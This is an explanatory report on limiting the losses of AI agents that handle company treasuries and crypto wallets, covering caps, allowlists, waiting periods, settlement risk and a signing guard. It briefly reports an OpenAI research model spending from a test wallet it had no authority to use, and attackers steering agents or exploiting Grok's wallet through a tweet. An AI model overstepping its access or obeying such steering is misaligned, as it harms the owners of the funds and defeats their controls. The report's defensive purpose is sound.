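The treasury can lose the full amount of a mistaken payment, so the strongest protection is to let the agent trade but not send money out. Crypto exchanges commonly let customers create an access key that can place orders but not withdraw funds. The example company can get much the same result at its broker by restricting cash withdrawals to one bank account in its own name.

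A trade-only agent can still lose money, some of it to a thief. Suppose a thief offers 10,000 thinly traded tokens, worth $1 each, at $5 and steers the agent into buying them. The agent pays $50,000 for something worth $10,000, without any withdrawal. The treasury's mandate and price collar largely prevent this. Its agent can buy only three funds and cannot bid more than 1% above the market, so a $60,000 order overpays by about $600 at most, and in a busy market the thief can't be sure of being the seller.

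The treasurer should also check what the exchange counts as a withdrawal, because a transfer to another customer of the same exchange may fall under a different permission. An agent denied one key may still be able to reach another. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model spent from a test wallet it had no authority to use.

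### Separate keys and several signers

The company has to pay suppliers, so some key must be able to send money. The treasurer gives the trading key to the agent and the payment key to the policy engine. An attacker who takes over the agent can then place orders but only propose payments.

Some services already divide permissions this way. Meow offers business bank accounts to companies that use agents, and its *AI Agent Banking Security* describes four separate permissions. An agent always gets the one for reading balances and transactions, which is all a bookkeeping agent needs. Stellar, a payment network, applies the same idea to staff. An employee in the Initiator role can create a batch of payments but not submit it, and one in the Approver role can submit a batch but not create it. A Financial Controller, however, can do both. Ekubo's *Security and privacy* describes a wallet in which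 an agent can ask for an extra review of a transaction but cannot approve transactions or override a refusal.

For larger sums, no single key should be enough. A multi-signature wallet accepts a transfer only if, say, two of three key holders sign it. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any one key in a year, and the thefts are independent. With *p* as that chance, the probability of losing at least two keys out of three is

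3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.12%.

A wallet that needs both of two keys has an even lower chance of theft, 0.04%. But if the owners also have a 2% chance of losing each key, they have almost a 4% chance of locking themselves out. The two-of-three wallet still works after the loss of any one key, so the treasury gives one key each to the policy engine, the treasurer and the finance director.

The calculation fails if the keys are not independent, for example because all three sit on one server. Several signers also add little if they all approve the same misleading request, which contributed to the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Someone who controls the signing system can bypass any check that runs before it. On 29 October 2026, attackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange, through its wallet-signing systems, according to The Block's *Binance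 says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it. Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* reports that transfers continued after the exchange halted withdrawals.

The component that holds the payment key should also check each payment, reading the amount and recipient from the data it is about to sign. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a design for agents that spend money, does this by running the policy checks and the signing code in one isolated process. The process ignores the agent's description of the payment and sends the request to a person if it cannot decode the data.

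### Approved recipients and waiting periods

An allowlist of recipients stops payments that an amount cap lets through, such as a $5,000 transfer to a thief. Each entry in the treasury's allowlist holds the supplier's name, the network and the full address. On some networks, an exchange receives deposits for all its customers at one address and uses a memo attached to each transfer to identify the customer. If a supplier uses such an address, the entry must include the memo, or the agent could pay another customer of the exchange.

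A list of approved addresses is only as safe as the procedure for adding to it. A thief who can't redirect a payment may instead send a convincing email saying that a supplier has changed its address. Staff should confirm the change by calling a phone number they already had, not one in the email. A small test payment catches a mistyped address but not fraud, because an impostor will confirm that the money arrived.

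A waiting period gives the real supplier and the company's staff time to object. When a recipient is added or its address changes, both signatories receive a notice, and the treasury waits two business days before making the first payment to that address. If it waited 48 ordinary hours instead, a thief who added an address on Friday evening could use it first thing on Monday, before anyone had read the notice.

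Neither measure helps if an approved supplier sends a false invoice or a thief takes over the supplier's wallet, so caps have to limit those losses.

### How much can leave before anyone notices

Suppose the treasurer allows the agent to pay out $20,000 a day without a person's approval, and staff take 36 hours to notice a theft. The loss depends on how the program defines a day. It can use a rolling window, adding up the payments from the previous 24 hours each time the agent proposes another, or a calendar cap, which resets the total to zero at midnight.

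In the worst case for a calendar cap, the theft starts shortly before midnight. The table shows a hypothetical theft that starts at 23:00 on Monday and that staff stop at 11:00 on Wednesday.

| Cap of $20,000 | Payments that leave | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling 24 hours | 23:00 Monday; 23:00 Tuesday | $40,000 |
| Resets at midnight | 23:00 Monday; 00:01 Tuesday; 00:01 Wednesday | $60,000 |
| Rolling, with a 24-hour delay | Requested 23:00 Monday | $20,000 |
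| Resets at midnight, with a 24-hour delay | Requested 23:00 Monday; 00:01 Tuesday | $40,000 |

With the calendar cap, $40,000 can leave in just over an hour if the theft crosses midnight, and a 36-hour theft can touch three calendar days. The rolling window allows no more than $20,000 in any 24 hours.

The last two rows add a delay, during which the transfer waits in a queue and someone can cancel it. If *C* is the cap, *T* the hours until staff notice and *D* the delay, the largest loss with a rolling window is

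*C* × ⌈(*T* − *D*) / 24⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The calendar cap adds one more *C*. If the delay is at least as long as the detection time, every fraudulent transfer is still in the queue when staff notice, and the loss is zero. The program has to count each payment against the cap when it enters the queue, otherwise a thief could queue any number of payments at once.

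The mandate's payment hours also limit losses. Payments stop at 17:00 on Monday, and 9:00 on Wednesday is 40 hours later, so a theft that staff catch within 36 hours can span only two payment days. Even under a calendar cap, the loss would then be at most $40,000. A rolling window is still the better choice because this protection disappears if detection takes a few hours longer.

Caps over longer windows limit slow thefts. A $30,000 weekly cap, for example, would reduce the $40,000 in the first row to $30,000. Shorter windows limit bursts, such as when an agent stuck in a loop pays $500 twenty-four times a minute. That agent would reach an hourly cap of $5,000 after ten payments, in about 25 seconds.

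The wallet's balance also caps how much the agent can send. If the treasurer keeps $60,000 in the wallet the agent uses and $140,000 in another that only people can sign for, the agent can't send the $140,000 even if the rules fail. Automatic refills would undo this protection unless they are capped too.

A delay does little good if nobody checks the queue. The company should notify both signatories when a payment enters the queue and let either of them cancel it alone, because cancelling a valid payment by mistake only makes it late. Holding $10,000 for a day costs about $1.10 in interest at 4% a year. When the delay ends, the engine should check the payment again, since someone may have paid the invoice by hand or removed the supplier from the list.

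### Circle's agent wallets

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers wallets for agents with several of these controls. A customer who sets limits must set four: per transaction, per day, per week and per month, each at least as large as the one before. The limits can apply to every supported Ethereum-type network at once or to a single network, and if both are set, the stricter one applies. If the customer sets no limits, the wallet can move 100 USDC a month, so forgetting to set them on a new network puts $100 a month at risk rather than the whole balance. Circle's guide doesn't specify whether the daily limit covers a rolling 24 hours or resets at a fixed time, so a customer who relies on that limit should ask.

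Circle counts a token allowance as spending, at its full amount, when the agent requests it. An agent that wants to exchange 5,000 USDC first grants the exchange's contract an allowance of 5,000, which uses up 5,000 of the cap. The trade itself doesn't count again. If the agent requested 15,000 as a precaution, it would use up 15,000, and an unlimited allowance would exceed any cap. This matters because a program that counted only completed transfers would record nothing when the money became available to somebody else.

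Circle also offers separate allowlists for contracts and recipients. A contract allowlist controls which smart contracts the agent may call. To grant an allowance, the agent calls the stablecoin's contract and names the address that may withdraw funds. The contract allowlist checks only the address of the contract being called, so if the USDC contract is listed, the agent can grant an allowance to anyone unless a recipient rule restricts who may receive one. Plain transfers don't require the USDC contract to be listed, so a treasury that only pays suppliers can leave it off the contract allowlist and put its suppliers' addresses on a recipient allowlist.

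These controls cap only USDC and Circle's euro stablecoin, EURC, so other tokens in the wallet need other protection. They also leave old allowances in place, and anyone who holds one can withdraw tokens without going through Circle. If the treasury's wallet had granted a 50,000-token allowance last year, the company could lose $50,000 on top of anything the caps permit. In May 2026 an attacker used existing allowances to drain $1.4 million through a flaw in an Ekubo Protocol contract, according to Halborn's *Month in Review Top DeFi Hacks of May 2026*. Before connecting an agent, the treasurer should list the wallet's outstanding allowances and set them to zero.

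### Cobo's policy engine

Cobo, a custody company, checks every transfer, contract call and message that an agent asks to sign. Cobo's *Policy engine* sets out three stages, and a refusal at any of them ends the process:

1. The engine checks whether the "pact", the record of what the owner has delegated to the agent, covers this type of operation at all.
2. It applies rules on the network, token, recipient, contract and value. Some rules cover all the owner's wallets, some a single wallet and some only the current pact, and the engine goes through them from the broadest to the most specific.
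3. It checks whether the operation would push spending over a cap in a rolling window of one hour, 24 hours, seven days or 30 days.

If the treasury's pact permitted only transfers, the first stage would block a token allowance, because granting one is a contract call. The second stage would block a payment to an unknown address. If the agent had already spent $17,000 of a $20,000 daily cap, a $4,000 payment to an approved supplier would pass the first two stages but fail the third.

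Cobo allows the operation, refuses it or requires the owner's approval. If it requires approval, Cobo holds the operation, notifies the owner and gives the agent a reference number to check for an answer. Once the owner approves, the operation goes ahead automatically. The owner may not answer for hours, and the facts behind the request could change in that time.

When Cobo refuses a payment, it returns a code, a reason in plain language and details such as the amount already spent, the limit and when the window resets. An honest agent can use these to reschedule the payment, but a steered agent can use them to find the largest payment that will pass, so the caps have to keep losses tolerable even if an attacker knows the exact limits. Staff should also get an alert when an agent repeatedly proposes amounts just below a limit.

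### Who may change the limits

A change to the limits can be more dangerous than any single payment. The treasurer can measure the danger by comparing the largest possible loss before and after the change. Raising the daily cap on unapproved payments from $20,000 to $50,000 increases the largest possible loss over 36 hours from $40,000 to $100,000, so the company should examine that change at least as carefully as a $60,000 payment.

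Thieves target these powers directly. BlockSec, a security firm, attributes a loss of about $76.7 million at Echo Protocol on 19 May 2026 to a compromised administrator key, which let the attacker create new tokens. Halborn reports that TrustedVolumes lost $6.7 million in the same month because it did not control who could edit a list of approved signers, so the attacker joined the list and approved the orders.

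The treasury already requires both signatures for any change that widens the mandate. It now also waits two business days before a higher limit, a new recipient, a new signer or a shorter delay takes effect. Shortening the delay has to be subject to the wait because a thief would otherwise do that first. The agent can ask for a higher limit but has no credential to grant one. Wang's design follows the same principle and requires the owner's fingerprint or face scan for an increase. Wang sets targets for the design, such as blocking at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or questioning at most 5% of legitimate ones, but has not yet tested whether it meets them.

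Circle confirms each change with a code sent by email. If the agent reads invoices in the same mailbox, it can also read the code, so the code has to go to a mailbox the agent cannot open. To edit one of Circle's address lists, the customer first resets the rules for that network and then enters them again, and it seems safest to disconnect the agent while no list is in force.

If a payment can't wait two days, a person should make it by hand from the wallet or account that the agent can't use. This leaves the agent's limits unchanged.

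### Tiers for the treasury account

The treasurer combines these gates so that most invoices need no attention and the riskiest payments need both approval and a waiting period. The tiers apply to bank and stablecoin payments together. Every payment must still match an unpaid invoice and fit within the mandate's $50,000 daily total.

| Tier | Supplier payment | Approval | When the money leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
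| Automatic | Up to $2,000, and no more than $5,000 in this tier in any 24 hours | Policy engine | At once |
| Delayed | Other payments up to $10,000 | Policy engine; either signatory can cancel | After 24 hours |
| Approved | Over $10,000 and up to $20,000, or any payment that would take unapproved payments above $20,000 in 24 hours | One signatory | On approval |
| Delayed and approved | First payment to a new supplier, up to $20,000 | Both signatories, after the two-day waiting period | 24 hours after approval |
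| Refused | Over $20,000; recipient not on the list; any token allowance | None | Never |

A steered agent could send itself at most $25,000 through the first two tiers before staff noticed at 36 hours. It could queue $20,000 of delayed payments at the start, which would leave a day later, and then send $5,000 of automatic payments under the next day's cap. Any other payments would still be in the queue. Without the delay, it could send itself $40,000.

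The separate $5,000 cap on automatic payments limits how much an agent could send by splitting a large invoice to avoid the delay. The agent could get two payments of $2,000 and one of $1,000 through, and the rest would move to the delayed tier. The tiers do not apply when the agent redeems stablecoins with their issuer, because the dollars go to the company's own bank account and a delay could be costly if the stablecoin were failing. The recipient of a redemption has to be an address that the agent can't edit.

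### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Several of these gates would have prevented the bot Lobstar Wilde from losing its tokens. On 22 February 2026, an X user called treasure David asked it for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana network, then worth about $320. He said he needed the money to treat his uncle's tetanus. The bot sent him all the LOBSTAR tokens it held, 52,439,283 by ChainCatcher's count. Strangers had created the token in the bot's name a few days earlier and given the bot 5% of the supply.

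Reports differ widely on the value of the tokens the bot sent. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives $250,000, while SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the bot's maker, Nik Pash (pashpashpash), gives roughly $450,000. The price was moving quickly, and ForkLog values the tokens at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $440,000 at a later price. But SolanaFloor says they were worth $441,000 when the bot sent them, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Nobody could have sold the tokens for any of these amounts, because so large a sale pushes the price down. The recipient reportedly sold everything within about fifteen minutes and received around $40,000.

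The amount the bot meant to send is less certain. It posted that it had tried to send "four dollars", but Pash says it had just bought about $300 worth of tokens to give away, as it had done for others.

According to Pash, the bot made the mistake after its session crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. He started a new session, and the bot read its old conversations to catch up. It resumed its habit of tipping strangers but didn't learn that it already owned a large stock of tokens. It bought the $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, saw 52 million tokens and assumed they all came from the new purchase.

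An X user called Branch suggested instead that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a number by a factor of a thousand. That amount is plausible, since $300 would have bought between about 36,000 and 63,000 tokens at the prices implied by the $250,000 and $441,000 valuations. But the bot's entire holding would then have to be, by coincidence, a thousand times the intended tip. Pash's account is probably better because it explains without any coincidence why the bot sent exactly what it had, though it rests on his own reading of the bot's records. SolanaFloor also notes that some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and Pash says fees from the trading that followed brought the wallet to over $300,000 by the end of the day. The transfer and its size are established, but its cause has not been confirmed.

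A $500 cap per transfer would have blocked this one if a program outside the model had calculated the value from the number of tokens and an independent price. Even the $40,000 that the recipient received is 80 times that cap. The cap would have worked under either explanation because the calculation did not depend on what the bot remembered. Caps like Circle's, which count only named stablecoins, would not have stopped the transfer.

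An allowlist of recipients would also have stopped the transfer, but it would have blocked every other tip to a stranger, and the bot was built to send those. A one-hour delay would have suited the bot better, provided that Pash checked the queue. He had in effect tried to limit the loss by funding the wallet with only $50,000, but that failed because anyone can send tokens to a public address. The treasury's mandate addresses this by blocking transfers of any token that is not on its list, including tokens that others send unasked.

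### Losses at Bankr in May 2026

Bankr, a service that carries out crypto trades from plain-language instructions, had two incidents in May. On 4 May, tokens worth about $200,000 left a wallet linked to xAI's chatbot Grok, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. A Bankr developer later said that 80% of the funds had come back. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that the recovery depended on cooperation after the transfer rather than on limits in place beforehand.

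On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its customers' wallets. It stopped all transactions and promised to reimburse the victims, as Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports. Some users said they had lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, but Bitcoinist had no confirmed total.

By August, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* listed a default limit of $500 per transaction and $500 in any rolling 24 hours. At that rate, a thief would need about 300 days to take $150,000. Bankr also offers a recipient allowlist with a waiting period for new entries, but customers have to turn it on. Both controls apply only to transactions that go through Bankr, so they would not stop a thief who had copied a wallet's private key and could sign transfers elsewhere.

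## Making settlement depend on conditions

Caps and allowlists control how much money leaves and where it goes, but not whether the company gets anything for it. Suppose the agent redeems $50,000 of the treasury's stablecoins by sending them to the issuer, which then wires dollars to the company's bank. If the issuer fails after receiving the tokens but before wiring the dollars, the company may lose the whole $50,000, even though the transfer passed every check. The same can happen in any exchange where one side becomes final before the other.

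### The failure of Herstatt

On 26 June 1974, the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, which had lost heavily on foreign exchange. It was only the country's 35th biggest bank, according to Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*. Several banks had bought dollars from Herstatt and already paid for them in German marks. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), an article in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that Herstatt closed at 3.30 pm in Frankfurt, during business hours in New York, and that the New York bank holding its dollar account stopped all payments out of it. The buyers got no dollars for their marks. American Banker's *‘Icon of Systemic Risk’ Haunts Industry Decades After Demise* (2011) puts the banks' losses at some $620 million.

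Regulators call the danger of losing the full amount in this way principal risk. In currency trading, it is also known as Herstatt risk.

Archive documents quoted by Norman show that the banks' attempts to protect themselves did further damage. New York banks held back payments until the accounts funding them had enough money, and on two or three days clearing ran until one in the morning. From 1 July, the New York Clearing House let banks recall a payment the morning after sending it. Banks recalled only two or three payments a day, but nobody could rely on a dollar payment until the next day. Some continental banks then sent pounds on condition that they could take them back if the matching dollars failed to arrive, and London's clearing banks refused such orders. Schroders told the Bank of England that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes.

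A right to take back a payment protects the sender by making the recipient's money uncertain. If a company asked its bank for a longer recall period on its agent's payments, its suppliers would wait longer to be sure they could keep the money. The lasting remedies instead link the two transfers in an exchange, so that one settles only if the other does.

### Delivery versus payment, and its substitutes

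NSCC reports against a set of international principles, CPSS and IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012). CPSS was a committee of central banks, since renamed CPMI, and IOSCO brings together the world's securities regulators. Principle 8 requires a settlement system to make transfers final by the end of the day on which they are due, or sooner where necessary. Under Principle 12, one side of a two-sided trade should settle finally "if and only if" the other does. Regulators have adopted Principle 12 in national rules, such as RBNZ and FMA's *FMI Standard 12* (2024) in New Zealand. These rules bind the operators of settlement systems, so a company that trades with a stranger outside such a system has to arrange its own protection.

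Under delivery versus payment, securities move only if the money moves. Payment versus payment applies the same condition to an exchange of two currencies. The transfers don't have to be simultaneous. CPSS and IOSCO describe a system that first blocks the securities in the seller's account, then requests the buyer's payment, and delivers the securities once the settlement bank confirms that the cash has moved. The block should be short, and no creditor or tax authority may have a claim on the securities while it lasts, because such a claim could leave the buyer with nothing after paying.

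Linking the transfers removes principal risk but leaves the cost of replacing a failed trade. Suppose a company has agreed to buy $100,000 worth of euros and the seller fails. Without payment versus payment, the company could lose $100,000. With it, the company keeps its dollars, but if the euro has risen by 2%, the same euros now cost $102,000 elsewhere. The company may also miss a payment it had planned to make with the euros.

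The largest payment-versus-payment system, CLS, opened in 2002 and settles 18 currencies. According to *Uncovering FX settlement risk*, such systems handled 36% of the currency obligations that banks settled on an average day in April 2025. Another 10%, or $1.4 trillion a day, settled without protection. A quarter of that could have gone through a payment-versus-payment system, but some trades missed the cut-off time. Same-day trades can't currently use these systems, so an agent that buys euros in the morning to pay an invoice in the afternoon needs another safeguard.

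One option is escrow, in which a third party holds the money or the asset until an agreed event occurs. Another is prefunding, in which one party pays in full before the other acts. Some dealer banks settle with customers this way, paying only once the customer has paid with finality or posted enough collateral. This protects the dealer and leaves the risk with the customer.

If both assets are on the same blockchain, a smart contract can move the buyer's stablecoins and the seller's tokens in a single transaction, so that either both transfers happen or neither does. It can't do this for dollars in a bank account or for a delivery of office chairs.

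Agents that buy data or computing from other agents mostly pay before delivery. Zhang and colleagues describe services that release their product once they see the payment in a block. This protects the seller, but the buyer can't reverse the payment and has to trust the seller to deliver. The buyer can reduce the risk by splitting the purchase. If an agent needs 100 data files at $1 each and pays for them one at a time, a dishonest seller can keep $1 instead of $100.

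| Arrangement | When the company releases its side | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery versus payment | When the system has secured the asset for it | Whether the asset is worth the price; what a replacement would cost if the trade failed |
| Payment versus payment | When the other currency moves too | Whether the money will arrive in time for its next payment |
| Escrow | When an agreed event has occurred | Whether the evidence of that event is true; whether the escrow holder is honest and solvent |
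| The other party prefunds | When the money has arrived with finality | Whether the payer had a right to that money |
| The company prefunds | At the start | Whether the other party will perform at all |

In every stablecoin redemption, the treasury must send its coins before the issuer pays, but it can redeem $10,000 at a time and wait for the dollars before sending more. In a crisis, the treasurer may prefer to redeem everything at once.

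### What to verify before releasing payment

Gong notes that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, whereas a payment instruction or a wallet signature changes rights at once. Evidence that the other side has performed therefore has to come before the signature. The policy engine should collect it from sources that neither the agent nor the counterparty controls. For an exchange, it should check:

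- **The asset.** The contract address or ISIN and the amount match what the company agreed to buy.
- **Finality.** Nobody can still revoke the other party's transfer. An emailed confirmation or a transaction still waiting for a block is not enough.
- **Control.** The asset is in the company's own account, or an escrow holder has it and no one else can withdraw it.
- **The deadline.** If the other party does nothing, the company gets its money back on a fixed date without having to ask.
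- **The company's own side.** The payment still fits the mandate, and the price is still within its limits.

Goods and services are harder to verify than tokens. Suppose the company puts $20,000 in escrow for laptops and the escrow holder releases it when the courier reports a delivery. The courier's record shows that a box arrived, but not that it contained working laptops. A delivery note written by the supplier is even weaker evidence. A better condition is a receipt entered by the employee who opened the box. However, this lets the company delay paying for goods it has already received, so a careful supplier will want a deadline for objections.

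### State drift

An approved transaction can become outdated before it executes, as the order did in the earlier share consolidation example. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) calls the change between check and execution "state drift". The change in that example was accidental, but on a blockchain an attacker can cause one deliberately.

Suppose a trading agent wants to exchange 10,000 USDC for WETH, a token version of Ethereum's currency, ether. (The treasury's mandate doesn't allow such exchanges.) It uses a pool, a smart contract that holds both tokens and sets the price from the ratio between them. After a 0.3% fee, the agent expects WETH worth $9,970. An attacker who sees the pending transaction buys WETH from the pool first, which pushes its price up by 10%. The agent's 10,000 USDC now buys WETH worth only about $9,060, and the attacker immediately sells at the higher price. Traders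 call this a sandwich attack.

An allowlist doesn't stop an agent from trading at a bad price in a listed pool, because the list doesn't restrict the price. It also doesn't detect changes to the code behind a listed address.

A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the current blockchain and reports its effects. Here it would report $9,970, the correct amount at the time of the simulation.

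A language model that reviews a transaction may do worse with a simulation than without one. Ghosh asked Claude Opus 5.5 to judge five swaps with a pool whose owner was about to replace its code. The model approved two when it saw only the request and all five when it also saw the simulated result, which looked clean because the simulation had run before the replacement. The simulation helped against fake pools that paid out almost nothing. The model caught one of five without it and all five with it. The model also objected to most of the swaps that were open to a sandwich attack, before any attack had begun, because the agent had set no minimum amount to receive. The test had only five cases of each kind, too few to show how often these errors occur.

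Checking again just before signing shortens the gap but can't close it, because an attacker can still act between the signature and the block.

### How Proof-Gated Signing works

The usual protection on a swap is a minimum amount that the trader must receive. But the agent sets that minimum, and a steered agent can set it to zero. The minimum also covers only the token that the trader buys, so a hidden transfer of something else would pass. Ghosh's guard sets its own requirements and applies them to the whole wallet. It is a program that holds the signing key, and it handles the 10,000 USDC swap as follows:

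1. It simulates the swap on a copy of the current blockchain.
2. It lists the effects: 10,000 USDC leaves and WETH worth $9,970 arrives. It refuses at once if money would go to an unlisted recipient, if an untrusted address would keep a token allowance, if a contract that the wallet owns would change hands, or if a token without a known price would move.
3. It checks the loss against the company's rule at every price within 0.5% of the current one.
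4. It derives the minimum acceptable outcome. The wallet may lose no more than 10,000 USDC, must receive at least 99% of the simulated WETH and may not lose anything else.
5. It proves that every outcome meeting these requirements also satisfies the loss rule. If the 1% tolerance leaves too much room, it tries again with no tolerance, and refuses if that fails too.
6. It signs a single transaction that carries out the swap, measures the result and cancels everything if the result falls short.

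The requirements in step 4 are post-conditions, because the wallet checks them after the swap but before the transaction becomes permanent. Nobody can change the price between the swap and the check, since both belong to the same transaction.

The loss rule is

*L* ≤ *s* × *V* + *f*.

*L* is the value that leaves the wallet minus the value that arrives, not counting payments to approved recipients. *V* is the value that leaves, also not counting those payments. Ghosh sets *s* at 3% and *f* at $25, which gives small trades some room for costs. Total losses in a session also may not exceed $5,000.

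In the worst case, USDC is worth 0.5% more than the guard assumed and WETH 0.5% less.

| | Simulated result, current prices | Simulated result, worst prices | Minimum result, worst prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value paid | $10,000.00 | $10,050.00 | $10,050.00 |
| Value received | $9,970.00 | $9,920.15 | $9,820.95 |
| Loss | $30.00 | $129.85 | $229.05 |
| Allowed loss | $325.00 | $326.50 | $326.50 |

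The worst permitted loss is about $229 against an allowance of about $326, so the guard signs. In the sandwich attack, the wallet would receive WETH worth about $9,060 at the guard's price. That is below the $9,870 minimum, so the wallet cancels the swap, and the company keeps its USDC and pays only the network fee. An attacker who reads the minimum in the pending transaction can still try to take the $100 between $9,970 and $9,870. A smaller tolerance would reduce that amount, but ordinary price movements would make more swaps fail.

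The guard uses a solver, a program that searches for any combination of price and outcome that breaks the rule. Ghosh concedes that this rule is simple enough to check by testing only the extreme prices. A solver becomes useful when a company adds rules that connect several assets, such as a minimum total holding of stablecoins.

The wallet checks how many tokens it receives, not their dollar value. If the market price of WETH fell by 5% after the guard's check, the wallet could receive the minimum number of tokens, pass every post-condition and still lose about $620. The proof holds only if the true price stays within the 0.5% band, and in a volatile market ether can leave such a band in minutes.

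### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the guard on a simulated network with a wallet worth about $1.85 million. The 260 scripted scenarios covered 14 types of attack and 12 types of harmless task, with ten variants of each. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, more than $1 reached an attacker or was destroyed, or if a vault belonging to the wallet changed owner. This definition doesn't depend on the guard's own rules.

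| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Harmless scenarios passed (of 120) | Value lost to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | $12.18 million |
| Simulation and loss rule, no post-conditions | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Static allowlist | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

State drift explains most of the difference. It occurred in 50 scenarios, and simulation missed all of them. The allowlist missed 40 and caught the other ten only because the pool whose code changed was not on the list. With Proof-Gated Signing, no attacker gained anything from drift. The wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions. In the remaining ten, an attacker who had read the post-conditions found no profitable trade that satisfied them, partly because the pool's 0.3% fee applied to both of the attacker's trades. The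 same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 per scenario from an unguarded wallet. A wider tolerance or a pool with a lower fee could make such an attack profitable.

The guard wrongly refused three harmless swaps of roughly $100,000 to $117,000. They cost between 2.2% and 2.6%, below the 3% limit, but the price band adds about one percentage point to the worst case, which pushed them over. The protection also uses more of the network's computing, which Ghosh estimates adds $0.10 to $3.08 in fees per transaction, depending on how busy the network is and assuming an ether price of $2,500.

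An independent audit found a serious error in the guard's first version, which counted the amount sent as the amount paid. A token's owner can program it to take a fee from each transfer. If the owner sets the fee to zero during the check and raises it to 90% before the payment, the wallet sends the approved amount but the supplier receives a tenth of it. Ghosh then added a post-condition on the amount the recipient receives, which stopped all ten variants of this attack, all of which succeeded without it.

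The treasury could use that post-condition for its supplier payments. The wallet would cancel a $20,000 payment unless the supplier's balance rose by $20,000, no other holding fell and no allowance remained. A limit order gives some of the same protection at the broker.

### The nine failures

All nine harmful scenarios that succeeded were slow drains. An attacker ran a pool that paid 98.5% of a fair price, and the agent traded with it 20 to 30 times. Each swap lost about 1.8%, within the 3% rule, and no check on a single transaction can distinguish such a loss from ordinary trading costs. The $5,000 session budget eventually stopped the agent, but it would allow 27 swaps of $10,000 that each lost $180. The attacker took between $4,530 and $4,760 in each of the nine scenarios, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 from unguarded wallets. In the tenth variant, the guard refused the first swap.

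The budget resets each session, so an attacker who can steer the agent through ten sessions could take almost $50,000. A company should instead count losses over a rolling window, as it does for transfer caps. Ordinary fees also use up the budget, so the company has to choose its size carefully. In five sessions of 40 random harmless transactions each, the guard passed 183 of 200. The budget caused nine of the 17 refusals, in three of the sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions.

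The 93.6% prevention rate applies to these scenarios and shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Ghosh, an independent researcher, designed both the guard and the attacks. The test used simplified pools and fixed reference prices, and it replayed no real thefts. Nobody has yet measured how often real transactions drift between check and execution, so a company can't calculate how much the guard would save.

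The proof is more general than the test, but it holds only if the agent has no other way to sign, the wallet's code works, the tokens report balances correctly, and the company has chosen sensible limits. The guard also doesn't cover permits, which are signed messages that let somebody else withdraw tokens later without a transaction from the wallet. If the key holder signs one for a thief, the thief could take the wallet's balance without the guard checking anything, so the key holder should refuse to sign permits.

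### An AI cash manager at a bank

A bank payment can't carry a post-condition that cancels it. In a real-time gross settlement system, such as Fedwire in the United States, banks pay each other one transaction at a time, and each payment is final immediately. Everything the payment depends on must therefore be true before the bank sends it.

Banks must also decide when to send each payment. Paying early uses up money that an urgent payment may need later, while waiting delays customers. In the BIS working paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose language model could make these decisions. They ran ChatGPT's o3 model ten times on each of three short scenarios.

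| Scenario | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting; an urgent $10 payment may follow | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10, with $1 and $2 payments waiting; a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank chooses how much money to set aside at 1.5%, given likely receipts, delay costs and dearer borrowing later | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

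The model handled the basic trade-off without special training, but its answers could be consistent without being good. When Aldasoro and Desai lowered the chance of the urgent payment to 0.5%, the model still delayed both small payments in all ten runs. Holding back $2 for a 0.5% chance of needing $10 makes sense only if delaying a dollar of urgent payment costs more than 0.2 / 0.005 = 40 times as much as delaying a dollar of ordinary payment. The prompt gave no delay costs, so there is no way to tell whether the caution was justified.

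In the scenario with $1 and $2 payments waiting, the bank could have sent the $2 payment instead with the same 5% risk of being unable to cover the urgent payment in full. Whichever payment it sent, it would fall short only if the expected $2 failed to arrive and the urgent payment came. Aldasoro and Desai also judge the model's choice not fully optimal.

Setting aside $5 was the cheapest of the obvious choices in the last scenario, but the model underestimated the chance of having to borrow. It put the chance at 0.045%, counting only the case in which both expected receipts fail. One failure is enough to leave the bank short, so the chance is about 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) = 1.8%.

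Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode, running on GPT-5, fill in an online form with similar questions. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent completed the form on its own and tended to refer the suspicious cases to a human. But each question offered the options to verify or flag the payment, which makes caution easier than it would be in a long queue where suspicious payments aren't marked. The agent released no real money in any of the tests, and in the three main scenarios it only made recommendations.

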